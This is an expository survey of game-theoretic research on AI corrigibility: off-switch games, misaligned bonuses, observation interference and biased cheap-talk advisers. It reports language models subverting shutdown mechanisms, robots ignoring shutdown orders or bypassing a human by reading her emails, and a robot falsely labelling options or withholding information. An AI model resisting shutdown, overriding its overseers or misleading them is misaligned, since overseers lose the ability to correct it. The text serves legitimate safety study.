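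In Benavoli and colleagues' version, the human first sends the robot a list of her choices between pairs of options, such as risotto recipes with different amounts of butter. The robot infers her payoffs from these choices, then acts, does nothing or defers. As in the original game, deferring is always optimal if the human is rational, and if she isn't, it can be optimal only for a robot that is uncertain. Benavoli and colleagues also ran 1,000 simulations in which the robot learned from 30 noisy choices. A robot that kept only its best estimate of her payoffs never deferred, because it treated that estimate as certain. They therefore advise against robots that learn preferences without measuring their own uncertainty.

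A robot can also mistake indecision for error. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025), by the same researchers, considers people who cannot rank two options. If a questionnaire forces such a person to choose, she may choose differently the next time, and a robot that expects consistent choices will conclude that she makes mistakes, which gives it less reason to defer to her. The paper proposes letting people answer that they can't compare the options. Developers who train language models on human preferences usually ask people to pick one option every time.

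### A bonus for going ahead

Now suppose the robot's reward departs from the human's because its developer adds a bonus b whenever the action runs. Assume also that the human never errs. Acting is then worth −2 + b to the robot, and waiting is worth 0.6(10 + b), or 6 + 0.6b. The two are equal at b = 20. If b is below 20, the robot still waits and the human still gets 6, so the misalignment does her no harm. If b is above 20, the robot acts without asking and her payoff falls to −2.

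The threshold equals the size of the harm because waiting and acting lead to different results only when the action is bad. If the action is good, she allows it, so the robot gets 10 + b either way. If it is bad, the robot gets 0 by waiting and −20 + b by acting. The probability of harm doesn't affect this comparison, so the threshold would be the same if the chance of a bad outcome were one in a thousand. If the harm can vary in size, the threshold is its average when the action is bad. If that average is still 20, a robot with a bonus of 21 would change the flight even if half of the bad changes were worth −36.

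If the human makes mistakes with probability e, a smaller bonus is enough to make the robot act without waiting for her, because it also loses its bonus whenever she blocks a good action. The threshold becomes (8 − 14e)/(0.4 + 0.2e), which is about 15.7 at e = 0.1. At that error rate, she would still get 4.6 from a robot that waits. But if she knew that the bonus was above the threshold, she would do best to leave the robot off and get 0.

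A large enough bonus for completing a task can outweigh any finite harm. In their second paper, Benavoli and colleagues propose ranking shutdown instructions above the task, so that the robot considers the task only when comparing options that respect the instruction equally. No bonus could then make it worthwhile to ignore the human. They cite experiments by Schlatter and colleagues in which language models including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. For most models, an instruction to allow shutdown worked less well in the system prompt than in the user's message, even though developers generally intend the system prompt to take precedence. Benavoli and colleagues acknowledge that their proposed ranking would be hard for a robot to learn from data on people's preferences, so designers would probably have to build it in.

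### A robot that is wrong about the reward

The theorem uses the robot's belief to calculate the expected payoff. Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) shows what can happen if a programming error makes that belief wrong. A robot chooses between a safe option worth 1 and a risky option worth 2 − 52θ. Only the human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky option is worth either 2 or −50. But there is a one-in-ten chance that a programmer has reversed a sign, so that the robot calculates 2 + 52θ instead and believes the risky option is worth either 2 or 54.

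The faulty robot prefers the risky option for both values of θ, so learning about θ from the human would not change its choice. It ignores her order to shut down because it expects to get more by continuing. The sign error and θ = 1 occur together 5% of the time, which contributes 0.05 × −50 = −2.5 to her expected payoff. In all other cases she gets at most 2, which contributes at most 1.9. Her expected payoff is therefore negative whatever she does.

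The result is better if the programmers make the robot obey a shutdown order without calculating whether it should. The human can ask for the safe option and switch the robot off if it starts on the risky one. She gets 1 if the robot works and 0 if it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But this fails if the robot can avoid the situations in which she can press the button. Offering it a large reward for shutting down doesn't help, because it would then shut down even when it worked properly. Compensating it for exactly what it loses by shutting down removes its reason to resist, but even a tiny gain from avoiding the button, such as reusing its parts, would lead it to do so.

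Carey wants the off switch to depend on a small piece of code that programmers can verify, so that it works even if the prior or the reward function is wrong. The robot would also need a reason to keep this code intact. Smitha Milli and colleagues had earlier proposed that the robot obey for a trial period and check whether its model predicts the human's orders. Carey replies that this check can fail too. If a robot cannot tell a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name, its predictions will look perfect, but it may carry out the bad action after the trial.

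Adam Gleave defends assistance games in a discussion of Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022). Gleave argues that every method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, and that, as far as Gleave knows, the researchers behind assistance games never believed they had solved the problem Carey describes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues listed wrong models as future work. This is a fair defence of their theorem, but an off switch is most useful when something else has already gone wrong.

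Gleave also concedes that learning can make the problem worse. A robot that has learned everything it can may have no uncertainty left, and so no reason to defer. This may be harmless if it has learned the human's preferences correctly. But if it wrongly concludes that she loves vanilla ice cream, it may dismiss her request for chocolate as a bias. One participant in the same discussion argues that human error is mostly manageable if the robot knows exactly how people err, and that the real danger is a wrong model of their errors. The flight example supports this. If the human errs half the time and the robot knows it, the robot switches itself off and both get 0. If the robot wrongly thinks she never errs, it waits and their expected payoff is −1. If she never errs but the robot thinks she errs half the time, it switches itself off and they lose the 6 they could have had.

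### When asking has a price

Waiting takes up the human's time, so the robot asks about the flight only if doing so reduces her payoff by less than Δ, which is 6. But when the robot is more confident, a much smaller reduction is enough to stop it asking. If it thinks an action is worth 10 with probability 0.99 and −20 with probability 0.01, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting is worth 9.9 before subtracting the value of her time, so it won't ask if her time is worth more than 0.2.

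Freedman and Gleave consider this partly desirable, since a household robot that asked whether to shut down before picking up each mug would be safe but practically useless. Benavoli and colleagues prove that a robot without uncertainty is indifferent between acting and deferring to a rational human if messages carry no penalty, but never defers if they carry any penalty at all. They advise people who value the off switch not to penalise the robot for sending messages. If the human's time is valuable, this makes the robot slightly misaligned, because its payoff omits something she cares about. It will then ask too often, which may be a reasonable tradeoff for keeping the switch usable.

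As in the delegation game, the human has no reason to mislead an aligned robot, but Benavoli and colleagues note one exception. If she knew she was about to make a mistake, she could gain by sending a message that misled the robot into correcting it. They expect honesty to be best when the players interact repeatedly, but leave the proof to future work.

Repeated play can also give the robot a reason to ignore a shutdown command, as Freedman and Gleave illustrate with a game of 100 rounds. Action A is worth −1 each time and action B is worth 1, but the robot doesn't know this. It proposes A in the first round, and the human tells it to shut down. The robot would obey in a one-round game, but with 99 rounds left, it does better to stay on and propose B, which can earn up to 99.

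The human can be given a third answer, "wait", which rejects the robot's proposal but leaves the robot on. A rational human will then say "shut down" only if the robot has nothing worthwhile to offer, so the robot no longer has a reason to disobey. This works only if the human judges long plans correctly, and people are more likely to make mistakes about long plans than about single actions. Asking about one small step at a time would reduce the mistakes but require many more questions. Small steps can also be hard to judge. A participant in the discussion gives the example of approving individual bits that a computer sends over the internet.

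Freedman and Gleave find it somewhat reassuring that most of their robots, when they fail, pause or look for more information and are unlikely to carry out the plan the human has just rejected. They suggest treating *corrigibility*, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, as a matter of degree. This view fits the 100-round game, where the robot's disobedience benefits the human, but it is less reassuring for Carey's faulty robot, which goes ahead with the worst option.

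### Learning without deferring

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their theorem to I. J. Good's classic 1967 theorem on the value of information. If information is free, an agent that maximises its expected payoff and is certain that it will update its beliefs by Bayes' rule never expects to do worse by learning more before it decides. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, argues that real robots may not meet these conditions. Designers may want a robot that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes, or one that uses ranges of probabilities when it lacks the data for exact ones. Both sometimes prefer not to learn. Exact Bayesian updating is also too hard to compute in general, so a sensible robot should doubt that it will always update this way.

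Extra caution alone does not stop a robot from deferring to a human who never errs. Waiting for her yields U if the action is good and 0 if it is bad, so it is at least as good as acting or switching off whatever U is. Caution matters once she can err. Suppose a robot values an option by starting from the worst outcome and adding each improvement multiplied by the square of the probability of getting at least that much. If the human errs 10% of the time in the flight example, this robot values waiting at −20 + 20 × 0.96² + 10 × 0.54², or about 1.3, so it still waits. It stops waiting once she errs more than about 16% of the time, compared with 43% for a robot that maximises the expected payoff. It then switches itself off, which is safer than acting without her approval.

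Neth's other objection applies even to robots that meet all of Good's conditions. A robot is thinking of booking a hotel for Alice and believes that this is worth between −10 and 90 to her, with every value equally likely. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. If Alice always answers correctly, asking her is worth 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. If her answer is misleading with probability ε, it is worth

0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

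so the robot stops deferring once ε exceeds about 1.2%. Alice might be lying, fooling herself, or speaking over a bad line.

The example also shows that a robot can value her answer without deferring to it. Suppose ε is 2% and she says no. There is then about an 84% chance that she doesn't want the hotel, but the robot would still book it. An unwanted booking is worth −5 to her on average and a wanted one 45, so the expected value of booking is still about 2.8. Because the robot is free to ignore her answer, it never expects to lose by hearing it.

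One reply is that the robot is right to book, given what it believes, and Neth agrees if its prior is reasonable. But the off-switch game was supposed to make people safe without anyone specifying their preferences correctly, and specifying the right prior over those preferences may be just as hard. Another reply is that such cases may be rare. Neth answers that misleading signals are common and that a single failure could be irreversible. In an example from Russell, a robot stops climate change with a plan that permanently turns the sky orange.

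A robot that recognised how bad an irreversible mistake could be would tolerate far more human error. If we keep the 10% chance that Alice dislikes the plan but raise the average harm from 5 to 500, G is 40.5 and L is 50. The robot then defers as long as Alice errs less than about 45% of the time. The danger therefore comes from a robot that underestimates the harm, as Carey's does. Neth doubts that any proof can rule this out, because assumptions strong enough to guarantee deference may not hold for real robots, and weaker assumptions guarantee little.

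The robot may have other ways to learn what the human wants. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that it might then disable the switch, gather the information and decide for itself. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on where the robot can get its information as well as on how well it judges its own uncertainty. Suppose the robot could read the human's emails to find out whether she wants the earlier flight. If the emails give the wrong answer 5% of the time and she errs 10% of the time, relying on the emails is worth 6 − 14 × 0.05 = 5.3 and waiting for her is worth 4.6. An aligned robot would bypass her, and on these numbers she would be better off. She would lose that advantage if the robot overestimated how well it understood her emails, and she could not correct it with the switch disabled.

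## The file-deletion game: when both sides know something the other does not

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything the robot knows and also knows her own preferences. Real robots often know things their users don't, such as what a piece of code will do. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) let each player see only part of the situation. They find that an aligned robot should then sometimes act without asking, even if the human never makes a mistake.

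In their main example, a human wants to delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only she knows which. The robot has either legacy code, which works on 1.0, or modern code, which works on 2.0, and only the robot knows which. All four combinations are equally likely. The robot can run the code, drop it, or ask her whether to run it, but it can't tell her anything else. Dropping or blocking the code gives both players 0, and running it gives both of them these payoffs:

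| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 3 | −5 |
| **Version 2.0** | −1 | 5 |

Modern code crashes the older system, while legacy code on the newer one does nothing worse than fail.

### Why the robot should not always ask

If the robot always asks, the human learns nothing about the code from its question. She therefore expects (3 − 5)/2 = −1 from letting the robot act on version 1.0 and (−1 + 5)/2 = 2 on version 2.0. She blocks it on 1.0 and allows it on 2.0, for an average payoff of (0 + 0 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.

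This is not an equilibrium, because the robot has a better response to her policy. Asking about legacy code is worth (0 − 1)/2 = −0.5, since she blocks the code where it would work and allows it where it fails. Running it without asking is worth (3 − 1)/2 = 1. Asking about modern code is worth 2.5, and running it without asking is worth 0. The robot should therefore run legacy code without asking and ask only about modern code. She then has no reason to change her policy, because the robot asks only about modern code, which she wants on 2.0 and not on 1.0. The average payoff rises to (3 − 1 + 0 + 5)/4 = 7/4, and no other pair of policies does as well.

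There is also a worse equilibrium, in which the robot asks only about legacy code and drops modern code, and the human allows code on 1.0 and blocks it on 2.0. Neither player gains by switching alone, but the payoff is 3/4, less than if the robot always asked. As with the paperclips and staples, the players need to settle on a good convention, in this case for what the robot's question means.

### When one player can decide alone

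Garber and colleagues call a player's information *redundant* if it adds nothing to what the other player already knows about the situation. If the robot's information is redundant, some optimal pair of policies has the robot always ask the human. If the human's is redundant, some optimal pair has the robot never ask. This is because the better-informed player can make any decision the other could have made, even if neither knows everything. In the original off-switch game the robot's information was redundant, which is why it could always defer to a rational human.

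Talking can make information redundant. If the robot could add "legacy" or "modern" to its question, it could always ask and she would allow only code that fits her version, so the payoff would be (3 + 5)/4 = 2. If she told the robot her version instead, it would never need to ask, and the payoff would also be 2.

More generally, better information for either player never lowers the payoff of the optimal pair, because a player can always ignore it. One arrangement of observations is at least as informative as another if the players could reproduce the second from the first by each adding noise to their own observations, perhaps guided by a shared random draw. Garber and colleagues use a 2010 theorem by Lehrer, Rosenberg and Shmaya to show that this holds exactly when the first arrangement gives the optimal pair at least as high a payoff as the second in every off-switch game of this kind.

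The players have to add the noise separately. Suppose an action is worth 2 if two fair coins differ and −1 if they match, and each player sees one coin. Their best expected payoff is 3/4, which they can get if the robot acts on heads and asks on tails, and the human allows the action when her own coin shows heads. If the human instead sees only whether the coins differ, and the robot sees nothing, the robot can always ask and their expected payoff rises to 1. They do better even though they know less between them, because the human now knows whether the action is worth taking.

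The result also depends on a shared payoff. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) proves that when an attacker is present, an informed AI can lower the payoff of the defender it is trying to help. With invented numbers, suppose a company's defences are equally likely to be strong or weak, and its AI can publicly prove which. A major attack gains the attacker 10 if the defences are weak and loses 10 if they are strong, while a minor attack gains 3 if they are weak and loses 1 if they are strong. An attacker who doesn't know the defences expects 0 from a major attack and 1 from a minor one, so it chooses the minor one, and the company loses 1 on average. When the defences are strong, the AI helps the company by proving it, because the attacker then stays away. But the attacker can then infer from the AI's silence that the defences are weak, and it launches a major attack that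 loses the company 10. The company's average loss rises from 1 to 5, and the AI could prevent this only by committing to silence in advance.

### Better information, fewer questions

Since a robot can always defer to a better-informed human, one might expect it to ask more often as she learns more. Garber and colleagues show that it may ask less often. In a variant of the file-deletion game, there are three equally likely versions and two equally likely kinds of code:

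| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| **Version 1.0** | 1 | −5 |
| **Version 1.1** | −2 | 3 |
| **Version 2.0** | 3 | 3 |

If the human can see only the first digit of her version, she allows code on 2.0 and blocks it otherwise, because running it on 1.0 or 1.1 averages −3/4. The robot always asks, and the payoff is (3 + 3)/6 = 1. If she can see the whole number, their best plan is that she blocks code only on 1.0 and the robot runs code A without asking. They then avoid the −5 and run the code in every other case, for a payoff of 8/6, or about 1.33. If the robot still asked about both kinds, the payoff would be at most 7/6, because she would have to give the same answer for A and B.

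A robot that knows less may ask less. In another of their examples, a robot can fix the bugs in a programmer's code. Fixing them is worth 2, 3 or 4 to a novice with few, some or many bugs, and −4, −1 or 2 to an expert. A robot that sees how many bugs there are asks first unless there are many, for a payoff of 11/6. If it can't tell "some" from "many", it asks only when there are few, and the payoff falls to 10/6.

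A limited communication channel can have the same effect as better information. The next table adapts an example by Garber and colleagues, with one payoff raised to break a tie. All twelve combinations are equally likely. The human knows which computer is involved, and the robot knows which code is involved.

| | Code A | Code B | Code C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Computer 1** | 10 | −20 | −2 |
| **Computer 2** | −20 | 10 | −2 |
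| **Computer 3** | −20 | −20 | 3 |
| **Computer 4** | 20 | 20 | 20 |

Without any messages, the robot should always ask, and the human allows code only on computer 4, for a payoff of 60/12 = 5. If the robot can attach one of two words to its question, the best plan is to use one word for A and the other for B, and to run C without asking, for a payoff of 79/12, or about 6.58. If it also asked about C, one word would have to cover two kinds of code, and the payoff would be 6.5. With three words, the robot should again always ask, for a payoff of about 6.92. Garber and colleagues show that when A and B are rare, a single extra word can take a robot from always asking to hardly ever asking.

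### A human who misses the point of the question

These plans work only if the human knows under what conditions the robot asks and draws the right conclusion from being asked. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) describes a warehouse robot about to take an item from a high shelf. The move is worth 430 if the shelf bracket is sound and −840 if it is failing. The robot's sensors show which is true, but the operator can't see the sensor data and puts the chance of a failing bracket at 0.3. If she infers nothing from being asked, she expects the move to be worth 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = 49, so she would let the robot go ahead. Asking reduces the payoff by 100, so a robot that expects this answer makes the move without asking, even when its sensors show that the bracket is failing.

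Neither player can do better by changing strategy alone, so this is another bad equilibrium. If both took a question to mean the bracket is failing, she would stop the robot, and her expected payoff would be 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 100 = 271. Tong shows that over repeated rounds she can come to distrust such moves, either from their results or from noticing that the robot has asked.

If the human infers nothing from the robot's decision to ask, more information can hurt her. In an example by Garber and colleagues, code A is worth 1, 2 and −4 on three equally likely computers, and code B is worth 1, −3 and −4. If she knows which computer she has, she allows code only on the first, because the two codes average −1/2 on the second. The robot asks about both codes, and the payoff is 1/3. If she knows only whether she has the third computer, she allows code on the other two, where it averages 1/4. The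 robot then drops B and asks only about A, and the payoff is 1/2. A human who understood that the robot asks only about A would get 1/2 either way. If she doesn't understand this, an aligned robot would gain by keeping her less informed.

### An aligned robot that withholds information

*Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) studies this possibility in general. It begins with a case where the robot should reveal more. The robot installs some software, which works half the time, and the human then decides whether to run an experiment worth 1 if the software works and −2 if it doesn't. Without an error log, running the experiment has an expected value of −0.5, so she doesn't run it. With the log, she runs it only when the software works, for an average of 0.5. An aligned robot therefore turns the log on. Earlier research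 found that a system trained on human ratings can gain by hiding error messages.

The robot *interferes with observations* when it takes an action that leaves the human with less information than another action with the same effect on the world and the same immediate reward. Emmons and colleagues find that an aligned robot may do this to pass on what it knows, to learn what the human wants, or to reduce her mistakes.

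For example, a human asks for a list of the available versions of CUDA, software for running programs on graphics chips. Only the robot knows which versions work with her other software. It can't message her, but it can remove versions from the list. If four are available and one works, a full list gives her a one-in-four chance of picking the working version. If the robot removes the other three, she is certain to pick it.

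Removing entries destroys information when the action is considered alone. But if the human knows that the robot's policy is to remove exactly the versions that don't work, she can infer that the remaining versions work, which she couldn't tell from the full list. Emmons and colleagues distinguish between interference by a single action and interference by a whole policy. They prove that there is always an optimal pair of policies in which the robot's policy as a whole doesn't interfere. If a policy did leave her less informed than an alternative with the same effects, the robot could switch to the alternative and she could add the missing noise herself, with no loss. So the rule that information never hurts in common-payoff games still holds when the players affect what each other sees. If the robot can send unlimited free messages, it also doesn't need to remove entries.

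The theorem assumes that the human plays her half of an optimal pair. If she instead picks what she likes best at each moment, the robot may have to interfere to learn her preferences. Suppose she chooses between two computers today, and the robot will choose one for her later. She cares a little about the brand of processor, worth 1 today, and a lot about whether a computer has graphics chips, worth 10 later, but neither of today's computers has them. If the robot describes both correctly, she picks her preferred brand and the robot has to guess later, for an expected total of 1 + 5 = 6. If it falsely labels one as having graphics chips, her choice reveals whether she wants them, for an expected total of 0.5 + 10 = 10.5.

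Most people would call that label a lie, but Emmons and colleagues avoid the word "deception" because a human who knows the robot's policy can still work out the correct probabilities. She could also get 10.5 without the false label if she picked the left computer to mean "graphics chips" and the right one to mean "no graphics chips", but she and the robot would have to agree on this beforehand. If both can talk freely, the robot doesn't need the false label.

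The remaining reason is human error. For example, a human chooses between two settings for a command, one worth 0 and the other worth 1 or 7 with equal probability. The robot can show her the full manual, which gives the exact values, or a summary that shows only which setting is better. If she chooses each setting with probability proportional to e raised to its expected value, the manual leads her to pick the better setting 73% of the time when it is worth 1 and almost always when it is worth 7. With the summary, she expects the better setting to be worth 4 and picks it 98% of the time. She therefore earns 3.86 on average with the manual and 3.93 with the summary.

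This gain is small, and it depends on how error-prone she is. If we multiply the values in the exponent by 0.1, so that she chooses much more randomly, the manual is worth 2.60 and the summary 2.39. The model also leaves out the time saved by reading a summary, which is the most obvious reason to prefer one.

In their experimental model, a human chooses one of five products. Each product has two qualities, drawn at random between 0 and 1, and its value is their sum. The human sees one quality of every product, and the robot sees the other quality of some of them. The robot can hide products, and she chooses among the rest by the quality she sees. Emmons and colleagues simulated 30,000 rounds in each setting. For a human who always picks the product that looks best to her, we can calculate the expected payoffs exactly:

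| Products hidden | Robot sees nothing | Robot sees all five |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.33 | 1.33 |
| 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 1.25 | 1.42 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.42 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 1.33 |

A robot without private information should hide nothing, while one that sees all five should hide two or three, because hiding more wastes too much of what the human knows. In the simulations, the robot also hides more as it sees more. When the human chooses almost at random, the robot does best to hide all but one product, effectively choosing for her.

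### Telling an aligned robot from a misaligned one

A quarter of the time in the file-deletion game, a perfectly aligned robot runs code without asking and the code fails. This happens whenever the robot has legacy code and the human has version 2.0, so such a failure isn't enough to conclude that the robot has a goal of its own.

Now consider a misaligned robot that gets a bonus b whenever the code runs. Like an aligned robot, it runs legacy code without asking, so doing so is no evidence of whether a robot is aligned. When the code is modern, an aligned robot always asks. Against the same human policy, running modern code without asking is worth b to the misaligned robot and asking is worth (5 + b)/2, so it stops asking once b is above 5. An observer therefore has to know what the robot knew about the code before treating a missing question as a sign of misalignment.

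The same applies to missing information. A short list may help the human or serve some other goal, and the human can't tell which from the list alone. Emmons and colleagues suggest that future systems could disclose when they withhold something and let users override that decision.

Designers may still prefer a robot that always asks. Garber and colleagues point out that the payoff the players maximise may not capture everything the human cares about, in which case the optimal pair may not be best for her. In the file-deletion game, always asking lowers the payoff from 7/4 to 1. Under the optimal pair, the robot runs code without asking half the time, so always asking is better for her if each such run causes more than 1.5 units of harm that the payoffs leave out. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) takes this approach by giving the robot a small set of utilities chosen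 to guarantee that it accepts correction and shutdown in an adapted version of the same game.

If the robot can name the code each time it asks, it can always defer and the payoff is 2, so deference no longer conflicts with payoff. Garber and colleagues leave open how often their counterintuitive cases arise in practice, and a robot that converses in ordinary language can usually say more than one word. But Emmons and colleagues note that the human needs time and effort to process messages and may not understand them. The conflict is therefore most likely to remain when the robot knows much more than the human has time to hear, for example after it has changed thousands of lines of code.

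## A small difference in payoffs: the biased adviser and the nearly shared reward

In the file-deletion game and its variants, the robot's payoff equalled the human's. Developers can rarely match the two exactly, but they may get close. A near match is sometimes almost as good as an exact one, depending on who commits first and how finely the players can adjust their choices.

### Nearly equal payoffs

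Suppose that the human's payoff u and the robot's payoff v never differ by more than δ. Let (h\*, r\*) be the optimal policy pair, and let r be any other policy the robot might switch to. Then

v(h\*, r) ≤ u(h\*, r) + δ ≤ u(h\*, r\*) + δ ≤ v(h\*, r\*) + 2δ.

The outer steps hold because the payoffs differ by at most δ, and the middle step holds because no pair gives the human more than the optimal pair. The robot therefore gains at most 2δ by switching policies alone, and the human gains nothing. A pair of policies is an *ε-Nash equilibrium* if neither player can gain more than ε by switching alone, so the optimal pair is a 2δ-Nash equilibrium.

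The optimal pair need not be an exact equilibrium, because a player who maximises its payoff will switch for any gain, however small. The pair is certain to remain an equilibrium only if every deviation by the robot lowers the human's payoff by at least 2δ. The delegation game had a wide margin of this kind, so the good equilibrium lasted until the bonus reached 8.

Without a margin, a small bonus can lead the players far from the optimum. Suppose the human and the robot exchange files in a format with 51 versions, numbered 0 to 50, and each picks a version without seeing the other's choice. If both pick version k, the payoff is 10 − 0.1k, so older versions are slightly better. If the robot is one version ahead of the human, she can open its files with some trouble, and the payoff is 9.89 − 0.1k, where k is her version. After any other mismatch, the files don't open and the payoff is 0. With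 an aligned robot, every matching pair is an equilibrium, and the best one has a payoff of 10.

Now the developer, who wants people to upgrade, gives the robot a bonus of 0.12 whenever it is one version ahead. If the human uses version 0, the robot gets 10 from version 0 and 9.89 + 0.12 = 10.01 from version 1, so it switches to version 1. The human then gets 9.89 if she stays and 9.9 if she catches up, so she catches up. The same reasoning applies at every version below 50, the newest. The only equilibrium, even if the players can randomise, is for both to use version 50, which gives the human 5. With a bonus of 0.10, all 51 matching pairs would still be equilibria.

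The robot's payoffs in this game are very close to the human's. If we subtract 0.06 from all the robot's payoffs, which doesn't affect its choices, the two players' payoffs never differ by more than 0.06.

The human can avoid the slide by committing to version 0. The robot moves to version 1, she gets 9.89, and nothing further happens. This protection is general. If she commits to h\* and the robot best-responds with r, then

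u(h\*, r) ≥ v(h\*, r) − δ ≥ v(h\*, r\*) − δ ≥ u(h\*, r\*) − 2δ.

So a human who can make a binding commitment, and knows what to commit to, loses at most 2δ to a slightly misaligned robot.

### A biased adviser

Economists have studied slight misalignment most closely in the case of an expert advising someone with slightly different preferences. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) introduced the standard model, a game of *cheap talk*, in which messages don't affect the payoffs directly and the listener can't verify them.

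Suppose a farm robot has tested the soil and knows how many tonnes of fertiliser, ω, a field needs. The human knows only that every value between 0 and 1 is equally likely. The robot sends her a message, and she spreads an amount a. Her payoff is −(a − ω)². The robot's is −(a − ω − b)², so it does best if she spreads b tonnes more than the field needs. Perhaps it has this bias because its developer also sells fertiliser.

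If b is above 0, exact reports cannot be an equilibrium. If the human believed them, the robot would report ω + b. If she subtracted b to allow for this, the robot would add 2b, and so on. Less precise messages can be an equilibrium, because a robot that has to exaggerate either a lot or not at all may prefer not to exaggerate.

Let one message mean that ω lies between s and t, and the next one up that it lies between t and w. She responds to each with the midpoint of its interval. When ω is exactly t, the robot must be indifferent between the two messages, so its preferred amount, t + b, must lie halfway between her two responses:

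t + b − (s + t)/2 = (t + w)/2 − (t + b).

This simplifies to w − t = (t − s) + 4b, so each interval is 4b longer than the one below it. Sobel and Crawford prove that every equilibrium divides the range into intervals like these, including with other payoffs and priors. Kono and Kandori (2021) corrected mistakes in Sobel and Crawford's proof that such equilibria exist, but the theorem still holds.

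If there are N intervals and the shortest has length ℓ, the lengths add up to Nℓ + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Since ℓ must be positive, 2bN(N − 1) must be below 1. With b = 0.05 it is 0.6 for three intervals and 1.2 for four, so the human can distinguish at most three messages. With three intervals, the lengths are 2/15, 5/15 and 8/15. The robot can tell her that the field needs less than 0.13 tonnes, between 0.13 and 0.47, or more than 0.47, and she spreads 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73 tonnes respectively.

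The average squared distance from the midpoint of an interval of length ℓ is ℓ²/12, and ω falls in that interval with probability ℓ. Her expected squared error is therefore the sum of ℓ³/12 over the intervals, which is about 0.016. When b is 0.25 or more, even two messages are impossible, so the robot conveys nothing. She then spreads half a tonne, and her expected squared error is 1/12, or about 0.083.

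| Bias b | Most messages possible | Error in the best equilibrium | Error if she commits to following the robot's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.0033 | 0.0001 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.0159 | 0.0025 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.0352 | 0.0144 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.0833 | 0.0625 |

For small biases, the squared error in the best equilibrium is about b/3, which shrinks to zero as the payoffs converge. If she always spread what the robot recommended, she would overshoot by b, and her squared error would be only b², which is much smaller. At b = 0.05, most of the error arises because she justifiably doesn't take the robot's recommendation at face value.

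She must commit to following the advice, because once she hears "0.45 tonnes" she would rather spread 0.40. Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 4* that a listener who can commit to a decision rule can achieve more than cheap talk allows. She can do better still by capping the amount the robot may choose. At b = 0.25, where talk is useless, a cap of 0.75 tonnes halves her error, from 0.083 to 0.042.

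The robot's bias also hurts the robot. Its expected loss is the human's expected error plus b², so in the best equilibrium at b = 0.05 it loses 0.0184. If it could commit to honest reports, it would lose only 0.0025. A developer with the same bias would therefore want to build an honest robot, if buyers could check its honesty.

### Several equilibria, even without a bias

The robot can also send random messages that the human ignores. This *babbling equilibrium* exists for every b, including zero, for the same reason as the equilibrium in which people press drink buttons at random. Its error is 0.083. With b = 0.05 there are also equilibria with two and three messages, with errors of 0.023 and 0.016. An aligned robot that babbles is therefore less useful to the human than a slightly biased one in its best equilibrium, and settling on the babbling equilibrium is much worse for her than the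 bias itself.

Before the robot learns ω, both players prefer the equilibrium with the most messages. *Selecting Cheap-Talk Equilibria* (Chen, Kartik and Sobel, 2008) gives another reason to expect it, by asking whether an adviser who sees the lowest possible state would gain by proving it. Suppose the field needs no fertiliser and b is 0.05, so the robot would like the human to spread 0.05 tonnes. She spreads 0.5 tonnes in the babbling equilibrium and 0.2 with two messages. In both cases the robot would rather prove that the field needs none, because she would then spread nothing, which is only 0.05 tonnes less than it prefers. With three messages she spreads 0.07 tonnes, which is closer to the robot's preferred amount than zero is, so it has no reason to prove anything.

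Chen and colleagues show that only the most informative equilibrium passes this test in the fertiliser game. They also show that an equilibrium in which higher states lead to higher messages, and higher messages to higher actions, passes if advisers are slightly averse to lying, or if a few advisers always tell the truth and a few listeners always believe their adviser. These conditions seem plausible for a robot trained to be honest, but they don't cover a human who has already learned to ignore the robot.

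The loss also depends on whether the robot can exaggerate slightly. An example from Wolitzky has four possible states, 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. An honest report leaves the robot b short of what it wants, and claiming the next state up overshoots by 1/4 − b. The robot therefore reports honestly when b is at most 1/8, so a bias of 0.05 does her no harm. At b = 3/16, claiming 1/4 when the truth is 0 misses the robot's preferred amount by 1/16 instead of 3/16, so honesty fails. With b = 0.05, full honesty fails once the states are less than 0.1 apart. As with the file versions, a large enough gap between the options protects her.

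Honest advice is possible even when the conflict of interest is large, if the conflict concerns only part of the decision. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods who gains equally from selling either one. Each good's value to the buyer is uniform between 0 and 1, and so is the value of buying nothing, which only the buyer knows. A shopping robot in the seller's position has no reason to lie about which good is better. If it tells the buyer, the expected value of the recommended good and the probability of a sale both rise from 1/2 to 2/3, and the buyer's expected payoff rises from 0.625 to 0.722. But the robot cannot credibly say whether the better good is worth buying, because it gains from any sale.

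### How people and language models advise

*Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) tested the theory in the laboratory. Advisers conveyed less when preferences diverged more, as the theory predicts. Average payoffs were close to those of the most informative equilibrium, but advisers were more honest than predicted, and their messages revealed more than that equilibrium allows.

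Language models reveal even more. *Truthful AI Advisors* (Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models the adviser's role in the same game, with the true state ω between 0 and 1 and the bias b between 0 and 0.12. Without further hints, the models typically reported the true state plus their bias. At b = 0.01, 99.5% of reports were within 0.002 of ω + b. On a scale where 1 means full information, the messages at b = 0.12 scored about 0.82, compared with 0.18 in the most informative equilibrium. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference.

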